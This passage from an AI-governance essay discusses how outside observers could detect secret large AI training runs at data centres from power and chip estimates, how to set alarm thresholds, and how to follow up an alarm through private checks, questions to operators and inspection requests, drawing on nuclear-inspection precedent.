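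The estimates for companies are no more precise than those for sites. They also aren't fully independent of the site estimates, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI converts power into chips using parameters from Epoch's data-centre database. The main weakness of this trigger is that it would detect a company's growth but not how the company used its chips. A large developer can double the largest known training run by reassigning some of its chips, without changing its total.

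**Requiring two kinds of evidence** would reduce false alarms the most. In the invented example, it raised the probability of a secret run from 9% to 41% for the observer with the low prior. It would also increase misses. If an outsider could get evidence of training at only one site in ten, a rule requiring that evidence would miss at least 90% of secret runs.

An observer would do better to use the evidence in stages, starting a private check when one estimate passes 1.43 times the record and raising the alarm only if a second, independent estimate also passes that level. If the record is known exactly, this would flag 81% of sites at twice the record (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.8% of sites equal to it. Relying on a single estimate and a threshold of twice the record would flag 50% and 0.4%. The observer would check more sites in private but would rarely trouble an owner without good reason. The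 observer could then use evidence of training to decide how far to take the inquiry, but would not need it to start one.

### What to do after an alarm

*How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for how to respond. Baker describes how international inspectors receive tips from national intelligence agencies, analyse their own limited information, identify a suspect site and then investigate it. They do this far more often under agreements that make such visits politically easier. The strongest of these systems has no known major failures, although only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations of the treaties Baker studied. The tripwire can provide something like a tip, but its user has no right to investigate.

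To check the estimate, the observer should first confirm that the site is operating, that both figures use the same units and that the record is the latest one. The observer should then check the cooling type, building size and assumed chips, where errors can exceed a factor of two. Ideally, a second analyst should repeat the estimate from different evidence without knowing the first result. These checks are private and take little effort, so they are worth doing even if a secret run is unlikely.

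If the estimate holds up, the observer can ask the owner how many of the chips can work on one job, who uses them, and whether a public model or announcement accounts for their use. The observer should also ask the tenant, who may be the only one who knows. A useful answer would include something the observer can verify, such as the name of a customer who confirms it, or a few days of power readings taken at short intervals.

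An operator will most likely not answer an outside observer, and its silence means little. It has no obligation to reply if it has signed no agreement, and few developers in Texas were willing to let even the grid operator publish their answers. Silence could mean more under a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

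The observer can request an inspection by passing the evidence to a regulator or another body with the power to demand records or enter the site. This should require more evidence than a large building, because an inspection can expose trade secrets and takes up both sides' time. Two independent estimates of size and some evidence of training would make a good case. So would a credible account from an employee, even if the site were below the trigger. The request should include the observer's assumptions and any innocent explanations not yet ruled out, so that the inspectors can test them.

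An alarm alone doesn't justify a public accusation. For an observer with the low prior in the example, accusing the company of having a secret model would be wrong ten times out of eleven. An alarm alone also doesn't justify sanctions, a halt to chip deliveries or cutting off the site's power, which could interrupt services for thousands of customers unconnected to the suspected run. Even for a full verification system with inspectors, Baker and colleagues advise caution about tools that can both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.
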